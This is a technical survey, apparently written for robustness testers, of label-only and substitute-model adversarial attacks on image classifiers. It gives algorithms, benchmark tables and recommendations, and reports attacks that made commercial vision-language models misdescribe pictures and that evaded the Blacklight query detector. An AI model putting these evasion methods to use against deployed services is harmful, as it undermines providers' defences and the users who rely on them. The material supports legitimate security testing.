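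Measuring exact differences would be a worse use of queries than collecting more signs. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, the flat-boundary formulas for labels and scores give a cosine to the true direction of 0.029 for an estimate from 200 signs and 0.036 for one from 200 exact differences. But those differences take 2,800 queries, and 2,800 signs would give a cosine of 0.109.

Cheng and colleagues also tried combining the 200 answers more carefully, by looking for a single direction consistent with all of them, but this needed about as many queries as the simple sum. They prove that Sign-OPT converges, but their bound contains a term proportional to $d/\sqrt Q$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. This term doesn't shrink as the attack runs longer, and with these settings it exceeds 10,000 even before it is multiplied by an unstated constant, so the evidence that the attack works comes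 from the experiments.

The tests used untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 network with 100 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the ℓ2 size of the change, followed by the share of pictures with a change below 3.0.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 (0%) | 17.40 (16.6%) | 4.62 (41.6%) |
| OPT | 83.85 (2%) | 16.77 (14%) | 4.27 (34%) |
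| Sign-OPT | 23.19 (8%) | 2.99 (50%) | 1.21 (90%) |

With 30,000 queries, Sign-OPT reached a typical change of 2.99, compared with 17.40 for the Boundary Attack. The paper's table calls these figures averages, but they are probably medians. The text describes Sign-OPT's result as a median below 3.0, and a success rate of 50 percent at that limit implies the same.

These distances don't show that Sign-OPT is worse than HopSkipJump, which had a published median of 0.84 on a ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries. The Boundary Attack reached 2.71 after 20,000 queries in that test and 17.40 after 30,000 here, so the two set-ups must differ, possibly in pixel scaling. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where Cheng and colleagues ran both attacks, HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller change.

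### Accelerated ray search

Sign-OPT uses its 200 answers for one step and then discards them. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum, a standard way to speed up optimisation by remembering where earlier steps were heading. Their attack, ARS-OPT, dates from December 2025 and keeps a second direction $m$ alongside $\theta$. Each update works as follows:

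1. Blend the two into a look-ahead direction, $\tilde\theta=(1-\alpha)\theta+\alpha m$.
2. Estimate at $\tilde\theta$, rather than at $\theta$, which way to turn, using one-query signs as in Sign-OPT.
3. Measure how steeply $g$ changes along that estimate, which takes binary searches.
4. Take a short step from $\tilde\theta$ to get the new $\theta$, and use a much larger multiple of the same estimate to update $m$.

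The multiple is large because the estimate captures so little of the true gradient. With 200 probes on a 224-by-224 picture, it recovers about 1/1,180 of the gradient on average, so the attack multiplies it by 1,180 before adding it to the record $m$. Each update is therefore very noisy but correct on average.

Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges faster than Sign-OPT if $g$ is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped). This assumption cannot hold because $g$ depends only on the direction of $\theta$, not its length, and a smooth function with that property can't be convex anywhere it has a slope. The theorem may explain why momentum is sensible to try, but it doesn't guarantee a faster attack.

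The tests used two networks, Inception-v4 and a Swin Transformer, and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The ARS-OPT-S version of the attack draws its random turns from coarse patterns of 56 by 56 pixels. This cuts the number of values to search from 150,528 (for a 224-by-224 picture) to 9,408, which would make the cosine four times as large if the coarse patterns captured all of the useful signal. QEBA and CGBA-H, two attacks related to HopSkipJump, reduce the search in a similar way. The table gives mean ℓ2 changes after 10,000 queries.

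| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Swin, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 10.64 | 32.95 | 21.73 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 9.90 | 27.53 | 25.27 |
| CGBA-H | 4.10 | 7.81 | 20.00 | 17.17 |
| QEBA | 3.66 | 7.02 | 18.00 | 16.52 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 7.21 | 24.02 | 12.99 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 3.92 | 3.99 | 15.37 | 8.31 |

Momentum roughly halved the size of the change in targeted attacks on the Swin Transformer, compared with Sign-OPT. It helped less on Inception-v4, where plain ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT in untargeted attacks and most of the improvement came from the coarse patterns. The comparison doesn't include a version of Sign-OPT with coarse patterns, which would have separated the two effects.

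QEBA, an attack from 2020, beat ARS-OPT-S in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 at every budget from 2,000 to 10,000 queries. In targeted attacks, ARS-OPT-S made the smallest change to the images on both networks at 10,000 queries, and by 20,000 queries the change had fallen to 7.38 on Inception-v4 and 3.79 on Swin. As in the tests by Ma and colleagues, the target was always the next class in ImageNet's numbering, so random targets might be harder.

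Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text descriptions. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if the typical change to a pixel value was below about 8 brightness levels. After 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT succeeded on 30.7 percent of pictures and Sign-OPT on 19.4 percent. After 2,000, the rates were 16.2 and 15.2 percent, so momentum needs time to pay off. (A version guided by a substitute model did better still.)

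### RayS uses only plus and minus

An ℓ∞ limit makes the search simpler. If no pixel value may change by more than 0.05, an attacker can change every value by the full 0.05 without exceeding the limit, and only has to decide which values go up and which go down. White-box attacks mostly end up at such changes too. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) therefore searches only directions made of +1s and −1s. The distance $r$ along such a direction is the ℓ∞ size of the change, except where a pixel is already nearly black or white.

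There are still $2^d$ of these directions, far too many to try. RayS starts with +1 everywhere and flips the signs of whole blocks. It first flips the entire picture, then each half, then each quarter, and so on, keeping a flip only if it brings the boundary closer. Neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same direction, so flipping large blocks makes useful progress early.

Before measuring the distance for a new direction, RayS runs a fast check. It queries the picture at the best distance found so far. If the label is still right, the new direction can't beat the current one and RayS drops it after a single query. (It can occasionally drop a good direction by mistake, if the label goes wrong closer in and then turns right again.) Only if the label is wrong does RayS run a binary search:

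- Query the midpoint between `start`, where the label is right, and `end`, where it is wrong.
- If the label at the midpoint is still right, the boundary is farther out, so set `start` to the midpoint.
- If the label is wrong, set `end` to the midpoint.
- Stop when the interval is small enough, and return `end`.

Chen and Gu's pseudocode appears to have the second and third rules swapped. A program that copied it would converge on one end of the interval instead of the boundary. It would return either the old distance, so that a real improvement is missed, or a distance of almost zero, so that an unchanged picture counts as an adversarial example. A tester can catch the near-zero error by querying the final picture once more.

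### A four-pixel example

Suppose a classifier gives the label "cat" to a grey picture with four pixels, each with the value 0.5. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the changes to the four pixels. The label changes when $4a-b-3c-2d$ reaches 0.8, but the attacker doesn't know this rule and sees only labels.

| Flip | Direction | Distance checked | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | − − − − | 0.50 (all black) | wrong | search finds 0.40 |
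| First half | + + − − | 0.40 | wrong | search finds 0.10 |
| Second half | + + + + | 0.10 | cat | drop |
| Pixel 1 | − + − − | 0.10 | cat | drop |
| Pixel 2 | + − − − | 0.10 | wrong | search finds 0.08 |
| Pixel 3 | + − + − | 0.08 | cat | drop |
| Pixel 4 | + − − + | 0.08 | cat | drop |

RayS ends with the direction + − − −, which is the best possible because every pixel changes in the way that helps the attack. At a precision of 0.001, the three binary searches take 25 queries and the seven fast checks take 7, or 32 in total. RayS used one query on each of the four directions it dropped, whereas a full search along each would have taken about nine.

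The result is always this good for a classifier that uses a simple weighted sum, if the attack gets down to single pixels. For other classifiers, Chen and Gu prove only that, with enough queries, RayS ends at a direction that no single flip can improve. RayS never gets that far on a real picture, because the fast checks alone use 8,191 queries by the time it has worked through 4,096 blocks, and each block still contains about 37 of the picture's 150,528 values.

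### RayS on ordinary networks

Coarse blocks turned out to be enough. Chen and Gu ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. These are the results on ResNet-50:

| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 14.2% | 655.5 | 1,344.5 |
| Sign-OPT | 36.0% | 2,434 | 3,103.5 |
| HopSkipJump | 19.9% | 183 | 749.6 |
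| RayS | 99.8% | 296 | 574.0 |

HopSkipJump has the lowest median query count only because the counts exclude failed attacks. Its median of 183 is calculated over the easiest fifth of the pictures, while the median of 296 for RayS is calculated over nearly all of them. A tester has to compare the attacks' success rates before comparing their medians.

On Inception-v3, RayS succeeded on 98.9 percent of pictures, with a median of 370 queries. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where HopSkipJump succeeded almost as often as RayS (99.7 percent against 99.8) but needed a median of 714 queries, compared with 343.5 for RayS. Chen and Gu acknowledge that Sign-OPT was designed for ℓ2, so its poor result here doesn't contradict the earlier one. Adversarially trained networks resisted RayS far better than ordinary ones.

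Almost no pictures were safe at this limit, but a provider who had tested a label-only ResNet-50 with HopSkipJump would have concluded that about 80 percent were.

### Comparing two directions without measuring either

RayS still uses about 10 queries to measure an exact distance each time a direction passes the fast check. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of these measurements by flipping two neighbouring blocks separately and comparing the two resulting directions at the same distance. If only one gives a wrong label, that direction is better, and the attacker needs no exact distance for either. If both give wrong labels, the attacker tries a shorter distance. If both then give the right label, the attacker tries a longer one.

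The best distance to try is one that each direction has an even chance of passing. If each passes with probability $a$, exactly one of the two passes with probability $2a(1-a)$, which reaches its maximum of one half when $a$ is one half. The attacker then needs an average of two tries of two queries each, so a comparison takes about four queries. This estimate assumes the two directions are independent, but the measured average was close, at 3.4 to 3.9 queries depending on the network.

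Wang and colleagues used the same limit and budget as Chen and Gu. The better version of ADBA succeeded on 99.3 percent of pictures on ResNet-50, with a median of 273 queries. RayS needed a median of 721 in this test, more than twice the 296 that Chen and Gu reported for the same architecture. Wang and colleagues used newer weights, which probably explains the difference. Query counts for ResNet-50 are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact version of the model.

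### The low-cost attack of January 2026

RayS and ADBA both start by brightening or darkening the whole image, which is a poor first guess. On ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues measured a median ℓ∞ distance to the boundary of 0.533 along RayS's starting direction and 0.339 along ADBA's. The median along their own starting direction was 0.069, close to the usual limit of 0.05.

DPAttack finds it without any queries. The attack cuts the picture into small squares and describes each one as a mixture of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, much as the JPEG format does. It measures how much the strength of each pattern varies from square to square and draws random noise with the same variation. It then converts the noise into pixels and keeps only the sign of each pixel's value.

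The reasoning is that networks tend to be most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in ordinary pictures. Liu and colleagues found correlations of 0.81 to 0.96 between sensitivity and variation for most colour channels of two standard networks, but only 0.03 for the brightness channel of ResNet-50. The networks were most sensitive to brightness, so the explanation is incomplete, even though the starting direction works well on ResNet-50.

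DPAttack also replaces equal-sized blocks with patches of neighbouring values that have the same sign in the starting direction. Equal-sized blocks would cut across these patches. Flipping whole patches reduces the search from about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 patches. Like ADBA, DPAttack compares pairs of directions.

The next table gives untargeted success rates on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The DPAttack column is for the version that uses about 15 queries per picture to set its own square size.

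| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPAttack's advantage is largest with very few queries and disappears by 5,000. Each rate comes from 200 pictures, so a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points. The 32.5-point gap at 50 queries is well outside that margin, but the 4-point gap at 1,000 queries is within it.

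On a vision transformer with a budget of 500 queries, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5 percent of pictures from its own starting direction. Changing only the starting direction or only the search left that rate unchanged, while changing both raised it to 85.5 percent. The new search didn't help on its own because ADBA's starting direction has the same sign everywhere, so it has no patches to follow.

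DPAttack was less effective against a large CLIP model on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions. It succeeded on 39.5 percent of pictures with 50 queries and 78.5 percent with 1,000, compared with 7.5 and 61 percent for ADBA. Against commercial services, with the ℓ∞ limit at 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on every test picture for Google and Imagga, 90 percent for Baidu and 75 percent for Tencent.

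The queries in such an attack are near-copies of one another, so a provider might be able to detect them. Blacklight, a defence that looks for this similarity, flagged 76.5 percent of DPAttack's attempts on a vision transformer and every attempt by RayS and ADBA. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to each direction, Blacklight flagged none, and DPAttack succeeded on 43 percent of pictures within 100 queries.

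### Targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ limit

RayS does badly in targeted attacks on classifiers with many classes. In tests reported in *GuidedRay* (September 2026), RayS succeeded on 38.9 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures within 5,000 queries, but on only 3 percent of CIFAR-100 pictures, both with a limit of 0.03. On ImageNet it failed on all 1,000 pictures, even with a limit of 0.2, because it never found a direction leading to the target class. Flipping one small block of an all-bright direction gives another nearly all-bright direction, so RayS keeps testing pictures that look much the same.

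The GuidedRay attack takes its starting direction from a photo of the target class. To get a cat photo labelled "fox", it randomly rotates, crops or recolours a photo of a fox, or adds noise to it. The direction is +1 wherever the altered fox photo is brighter than the cat photo and −1 wherever it is darker. GuidedRay then moves the cat photo along this direction by the typical difference between the two pictures, and queries the model once. If the label is "fox", it measures the distance to the boundary and continues with the block flips of RayS. If not, it tries again with a new random change to the fox photo.

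Most starting directions fail because keeping only the signs discards how much each pixel differs. On ImageNet, a direction from a photo of the target class reached that class at some point along its length in 10.1 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent for a photo of another class. The paper also reports that the single-query test accepts 47.2 percent of directions from target-class photos. The 10.1 and 47.2 percent figures can't both be right as described, since one query on a line can't succeed more often than a scan of the whole line. The 47.2 percent may be the share of usable directions that the test accepts.

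GuidedRay succeeds much more often with more photos, as the next table shows for DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, with random targets and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2.

| Photos of the target class | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 27.5% | 38.1% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 31.3% | 43.3% | 71.4% |
| 30 | 36.2% | 50.9% | 77.4% |

With one photo and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay's success rate was only about 5 points higher than HopSkipJump's. It also had little room to rise, because even with 10,000 queries GuidedRay found a usable starting direction for only 42 percent of pictures. HopSkipJump doesn't have this problem, because it starts from the target photo itself. Its success rate rose by 10 points between 3,000 and 5,000 queries, while GuidedRay's rose by less than 5. An attacker with one photo and many queries may therefore do better with HopSkipJump.

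GuidedRay did much better on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded on 81.0 percent of pictures with 5,000 queries, one photo and a limit of 0.03. On CIFAR-100, the rate was 30.4 percent. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, GuidedRay and RayS both succeeded on 67.6 percent of pictures with 1,000 queries and a limit of 0.03.

### Which attacks to run

The choice depends on the limit and the goal. These are the strongest label-only attacks that need no substitute model, judging by the tests above:

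| Goal | Run first | Add |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, untargeted | DPAttack | RayS or ADBA, as a check |
| ℓ∞, targeted | GuidedRay, with 10 or more photos of the target | HopSkipJump in its ℓ∞ version, for budgets above 5,000 |
| ℓ2, untargeted | ARS-OPT-S | QEBA or CGBA-H |
| ℓ2, targeted | ARS-OPT-S | QEBA |

For an untargeted ℓ∞ test, 1,000 queries per picture should be enough to show that an ordinary ImageNet network is vulnerable at a limit of 0.05. A service that resists the attack for longer either has an unusually robust model or is interfering with the attack, such as by resizing the picture. RayS is useful because it has almost no settings to get wrong. If DPAttack does worse than RayS with the same number of queries, the tester should suspect the DPAttack implementation.

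The ℓ2 recommendations are less certain because the ranking changed between the two networks Xu and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack also beats CGBA-H and several other attacks under ℓ2 limits, so it is worth adding when the budget is a few hundred queries. Nobody has compared DPAttack with ARS-OPT-S on the same images.

The largest gap in the evidence is for targeted ℓ∞ attacks. GuidedRay's ImageNet results use a perturbation limit of 0.2, which allows a plainly visible change. Failure at 0.05 would be weak evidence about the output format until someone shows that GuidedRay can succeed at that limit on an undefended network.

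Attacks built on plus and minus signs also have an advantage against real services. At a distance of 0.05, they change every pixel value by about 13 brightness levels, which survives conversion to an ordinary image file. Sign-OPT and ARS-OPT rely on very small changes of direction, which rounding to whole brightness levels can erase, so they need the same adjustments as HopSkipJump.

Since the attacks fail on different pictures, the tester should run at least two and count a picture as safe only if all of them fail on it. The query budget for that picture is the total used by all the attacks, including the queries each one used to find its starting direction.

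## Testing with a substitute model

Pictures that fool one classifier often fool another built for the same task, which researchers call transfer. An attacker can therefore develop the pictures on a substitute, a model whose scores and gradients they can see in full, and then send the finished pictures to the target. The target's output format then hardly matters, because an attacker can train a substitute using only the target's labels, or download a ready-made one, which requires no answers from the target.

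### Training a substitute from labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced a procedure for attacking a label-only classifier this way:

1. Collect a few ordinary inputs, such as ten pictures of each digit from 0 to 9, and query the target for their labels.
2. Train a network of a suitable type on those labels. This is the substitute.
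3. For each picture, compute how the substitute's score for the target's label responds to each pixel. Shift every pixel by a small amount in the direction that raises that score, and add the shifted picture to the set.
4. Query the target for the labels of the new pictures, and retrain the substitute on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times. Then build adversarial examples on the substitute with a white-box attack, and send them to the target.

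Step 3 turns the set $S_\rho$ into

$$S_{\rho+1}=S_\rho\cup\big\{x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{c(x)}(x)\big):x\in S_\rho\big\}$$

where $c(x)$ is the target's label, $F_{c(x)}$ is the substitute's score for it, and $\lambda$ is the size of the shift, usually 0.1. The substitute's output changes quickly in these directions, so labels there say more about where the target's boundary lies. When Papernot and colleagues queried random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

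The set doubles in each round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. Reversing the direction of the shift every few rounds raised the substitute's agreement with a target network from 78 to 89 percent of test pictures. Extending only 400 randomly chosen pictures per round, after the first three rounds, reduced the number of queries needed for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600. With both refinements, the agreement was 83 percent.

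### MetaMind, Amazon and Google in 2016

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on three commercial platforms that automatically trained classifiers on a customer's data. They uploaded the MNIST digits to their own accounts, so they attacked only their own classifiers, but they didn't choose the models or see their weights. MetaMind returned only labels. Amazon also returned probabilities, which the researchers discarded.

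MetaMind's classifier got 84.24 percent of the pictures wrong when every pixel was changed by up to 0.3, or about 77 brightness levels. That substitute started from 150 MNIST test pictures. Another started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, and its pictures fooled MetaMind's classifier 78.72 percent of the time. This second substitute read only 67 percent of ordinary test digits correctly, so a substitute can evidently be useful to an attacker even if it is a poor classifier.

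The next table gives the error rates on Amazon and Google for two kinds of substitute, a neural network and logistic regression, which classifies by weighted sums of the pixels.

| Training queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic | Google, network | Google, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
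| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These old results are weak evidence about a current image service, because the pictures had only 784 pixels and ten classes, and the changes were large. The rates also include the 5 to 8 percent of digits that the classifiers misread without any attack. A tester repeating the experiment should send the same pictures with random changes of the same size, to see how many errors the noise alone causes.

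After 800 training queries, the attacker could produce 10,000 adversarial examples without querying the target again, an average of less than a tenth of a query per picture. The claim that label-only output forces an attacker to make thousands of queries per picture therefore doesn't apply to this attack. A cap on each customer's total queries might defend against it, but Papernot and colleagues point out that attackers could divide the queries among several accounts.

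Training a substitute takes more queries when inputs are larger and the task is more complex. Later attacks on ImageNet classifiers mostly start from a public pretrained model.

### Correcting the substitute with labels

If a transferred picture fails, the attacker doesn't learn how to fix it. Hybrid attacks take a likely direction from a substitute model and correct it with label-only queries. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) presents one such attack, SQBA, which builds on HopSkipJump.

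SQBA changes the original picture along the substitute's gradient and uses a binary search to find the target's boundary. It computes the substitute's gradient at several points on the line between the original and the current picture, tries each gradient as the next move, and keeps the one that produces the misclassified picture closest to the original. When these moves become too small to help, SQBA switches to HopSkipJump's random probes, but uses about a tenth as many as HopSkipJump does.

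The tests used 1,000 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and counted only untargeted changes whose ℓ2 norm was at most 10 percent of the picture's. For a picture of medium brightness, that is about 13 brightness levels per value. ResNet-18 was the substitute for both targets.

| Target and attack | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, HopSkipJump | 2.2% | 10.2% | 40.8% |
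| VGG-16, Sign-OPT | 11.4% | 13.6% | 15.7% |
| VGG-16, SQBA | 65.5% | 69.2% | 80.9% |
| EfficientNet-B3, HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 5.2% | 24.6% |
| EfficientNet-B3, Sign-OPT | 5.5% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| EfficientNet-B3, SQBA | 33.8% | 38.2% | 55.2% |

Park and colleagues report that SQBA succeeds about five times as often as the benchmarks at 100 and 250 queries. That holds for these two targets and one of the two CIFAR-10 networks they tested, but the ratio was below three on the other network. By 1,000 queries, the ratio on ImageNet had fallen to about two.

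Much of that lead probably comes from SQBA's starting picture. Ma and colleagues gave several hybrid attacks a better start by first running an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute. With ResNet-50 as the substitute for ResNet-101, this raised SQBA's success rate at 1,000 queries from 78.7 to 88.5 percent. The success rate of an older hybrid, the Biased Boundary Attack, rose from 47.6 to 89.8 percent. A tester without a hybrid attack could get some of the same benefit by starting an ordinary label-only attack from a transferred picture.

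### How much to trust the substitute

The 2025 attack by Ma and colleagues adds a substitute model to Sign-OPT, which searches for the direction in which the label changes at the shortest distance from the input. The attacker follows the current direction on the substitute until its label changes, without querying the target. The attacker then uses the gradient at that point to find which change of direction would shorten this distance on the substitute, and has to decide how much weight to give that change on the target.

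Prior-Sign-OPT, the simpler version, treats the substitute's direction as one of Sign-OPT's 200 probes and spends one query on checking whether it helps. This makes little use of a good substitute. Even if its direction were perfect, it would get the same weight as each random probe, and the estimate's cosine to the true direction would be only $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07.

Prior-OPT instead measures how much each turn changes the distance $g$:

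$$\hat g=\frac{g(\theta+\sigma p)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p+\frac{g(\theta+\sigma v)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,v$$

Here $p$ is the substitute's direction, $v$ is a single direction that combines the random probes, and $\sigma$ is a small step. Each measurement takes a binary search, but the attacker needs only one for $p$ and one for $v$. If $p$ has a cosine of $\alpha$ to the true direction, Ma and colleagues prove that the estimate's mean squared cosine is

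$$\alpha^2+\frac{1-\alpha^2}{d-1}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-2)+1\right)$$

for $q$ directions in total and $d$ pixel values. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, which means that the substitute's direction is 84 degrees off. On a 224-by-224 colour picture with $q=200$, Sign-OPT's cosine is about 0.029, Prior-Sign-OPT's is 0.036 and Prior-OPT's is 0.104. Reaching 0.104 with random probes alone would take about 2,600 queries. So the substitute can be wrong about most of the direction and still save the attacker a lot of work.

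### When the substitute is too different

The table below gives the mean ℓ2 change after 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are convolutional networks, and the other models are vision transformers.

| Target | Sign-OPT, no substitute | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 | Prior-OPT, ConViT | Prior-OPT, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 4.75 | 2.16 | not reported | not reported |
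| ViT | 4.57 | 5.20 | 3.75 | 3.61 |
| GC ViT | 7.19 | 6.07 | 4.45 | 3.70 |
| Swin | 9.90 | 9.63 | 5.56 | 4.90 |

Using ResNet-50 as the substitute more than halved the change needed to fool ResNet-101, a close relative, but made the attack on ViT slightly worse than using no substitute, presumably because the binary searches used more queries than ResNet-50's directions saved. Using ConViT as the substitute helped on all three transformers.

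Differences in training data seem to do less harm. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, while the substitutes learned from ImageNet. With 10,000 queries and the same limit as in the earlier CLIP test, Prior-OPT succeeded on 51.4 percent of pictures with ResNet-50 as the substitute and 89.8 percent with five substitutes, while Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4 percent.

Targeted attacks benefit much less. A direction that leads to "fox" on the target may lead to some other class on the substitute, so Ma and colleagues had to choose a new target class for the substitute. These are the targeted success rates against GC ViT, with ResNet-50 and ConViT as substitutes:

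| Attack | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, random probes only | 1.9% | 8.5% | 61.2% |
| Prior-OPT, substitutes' directions only | 12.5% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Prior-OPT, both | 9.2% | 24.7% | 60.7% |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, both | 3.3% | 15.8% | 66.0% |

The attack that used only the substitutes' directions did best at 2,000 queries and then stopped improving. At 20,000 queries, Prior-OPT did no better than Sign-OPT. A test of targeted attacks with a large query budget should therefore include Prior-Sign-OPT or an attack without a substitute.

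Adversarial training weakens hybrid attacks too. With GoogLeNet as the substitute and 1,000 queries, SQBA's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network fell from 79.2 to 22.5 percent when the target was adversarially trained. HopSkipJump, which uses no substitute, reached 22.1 percent. But GoogLeNet had ordinary training, which probably made the defence look somewhat more effective than it is. Ma and colleagues used adversarially trained substitutes against such targets, and got their best results with two of them.

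Transfer attacks can also reveal when adversarial training has only masked a network's gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained one MNIST network on adversarial changes of 0.15 and another on changes of 0.3, then attacked both with changes of 0.3. Against the first network, a one-step white-box attack, which used the network's own weights, succeeded 10.12 percent of the time, while pictures made with a substitute succeeded 38.54 percent of the time. Against the second, pictures made with a substitute succeeded 1.31 percent of the time. If transferred pictures succeed more often than a white-box attack, the white-box result can't be evidence of robustness.

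### Vision-language services in 2026

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in text, so they may have no class scores to return. Attacks on them often rely entirely on transfer. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tried to make commercial models describe one picture as if it were another. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, uses four public CLIP image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers. They change the source picture until random crops of it produce numbers close to those of the target picture, then send it to the commercial model.

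The tests used 100 pairs of pictures and an ℓ∞ limit of 16 brightness levels. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the services in the table, judged whether each description, including its own, matched the target picture. The last column shows results for a stricter test, in which the description had to match every keyword that people had assigned to the target.

| Service | Four CLIP encoders | Two more substitutes added | Four encoders, all keywords |
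|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 73% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 75% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 99% | 48% |

So targeted transfer works on recent services, at least when a roughly matching description counts as success. The success rate depends heavily on the size of the change, and with a limit of 4 levels, no attack exceeded 20 percent on the GPT-6 models. The paper also reports different rates for what appears to be the same attack with the same settings, ranging from 60 to 69 percent on GPT-6 Astra and from 58 to 76 percent on the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

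An untargeted attack can succeed with one substitute model. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports success rates of about 67 percent on the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, using pictures built on a single public model. To count as a success, an attack only had to produce a caption that no longer fitted the picture.

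*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for why attacks often transfer weakly between image encoders. The researchers marked the fifth of each picture that mattered most to each model, then measured the overlap between two models by dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered. The overlap was 0.16 for two encoders, SigLIP and a large CLIP model. It was 0.11 for that CLIP model and LLaVA, a complete vision-language model, which is about what two randomly chosen fifths would score. An attack that concentrates on the regions one model uses may therefore miss the regions that matter to another.

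### Choosing substitutes for a test

A badly chosen substitute makes the target look safer than it is. Zhao and colleagues compared pairs of CLIP encoders that cut pictures into squares of different sizes. Against Claude 3.7, attacks built with a 32-pixel pair succeeded 70 percent of the time and those built with a 14-pixel pair only 6 percent, so a test using only the 14-pixel pair would have greatly underestimated the risk. Against GPT-4o, the 14-pixel pair did better, by 94 percent to 79.

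The tester should begin with the available model most similar to the target. A provider can train a second network with the same architecture and data, or use an earlier version of its own model. In Papernot and colleagues' comparison of nine substitute architectures, the one identical to the target had the highest transfer rate, 75.74 percent, and the lowest rate was 43.48 percent. They describe the effect of architecture as limited, which seems to understate it. An outside attacker may not have such a close copy, so the tester should report this result as a worst case, separately from the results with public models. If the provider built its classifier on a public encoder, the public models should include that encoder, since attackers can download it too.

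Three to five substitutes from different model families are a reasonable minimum. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), an attack on shopping agents succeeded against GPT-4o 13 or 16 percent of the time with one substitute, 41 percent with two and 45 percent with four. The paper describes these figures as rounded and descriptive. Ma and colleagues found that going from three substitutes to five barely changed the result on ResNet-101 but reduced the mean change from 3.69 to 2.58 on Swin. If the target is adversarially trained, some of the substitutes should be too.

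Before sending the pictures to the target, the tester should check that they fool the substitutes nearly every time. If they don't, the white-box attack is broken or too weak, and its failure on the target isn't evidence that the target is robust. The tester should also choose the substitutes using one set of pictures, report results on another, and count the queries used to make the choice. Zhao and colleagues picked their four encoders by comparing candidate sets on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, so although their attack needs no feedback for each picture, its design used some answers from commercial services.

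## Testing text classifiers and language models that hide their probabilities

Label-only attacks on pictures rely on tiny changes and on blending one picture into another, and text allows neither. Misspellings aside, the smallest change an attacker can make to a sentence is to swap a word, and no sentence lies halfway between "a good film" and "a dull film". Programs represent words as lists of numbers called word vectors, but a point between two vectors seldom corresponds to a word, so the attacker can't send it to the classifier.

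This rules out the usual binary search. An attacker could replace 20 words, then use about five queries to find a point where restoring them in a fixed order changes the label back. But that point depends on the order and doesn't reveal the smallest set of replacements that would change the label.

Researchers report the share of words changed and a similarity score from a separate model that compares the meanings of the original and altered texts, because pixel distances don't apply to text. For example, changing one word in a 20-word review changes 5 percent of the words.

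### Replacing many words, then restoring them

Most label-only attacks on text start with a heavily altered version and work back towards the original, much as the Boundary Attack does with pictures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, describe a typical one:

1. Replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes. Word vectors supply 50 candidates for each word.
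2. Restore the original word that brings the text closest to its original meaning while the label stays wrong. Repeat until restoring any other word would bring back the right label.
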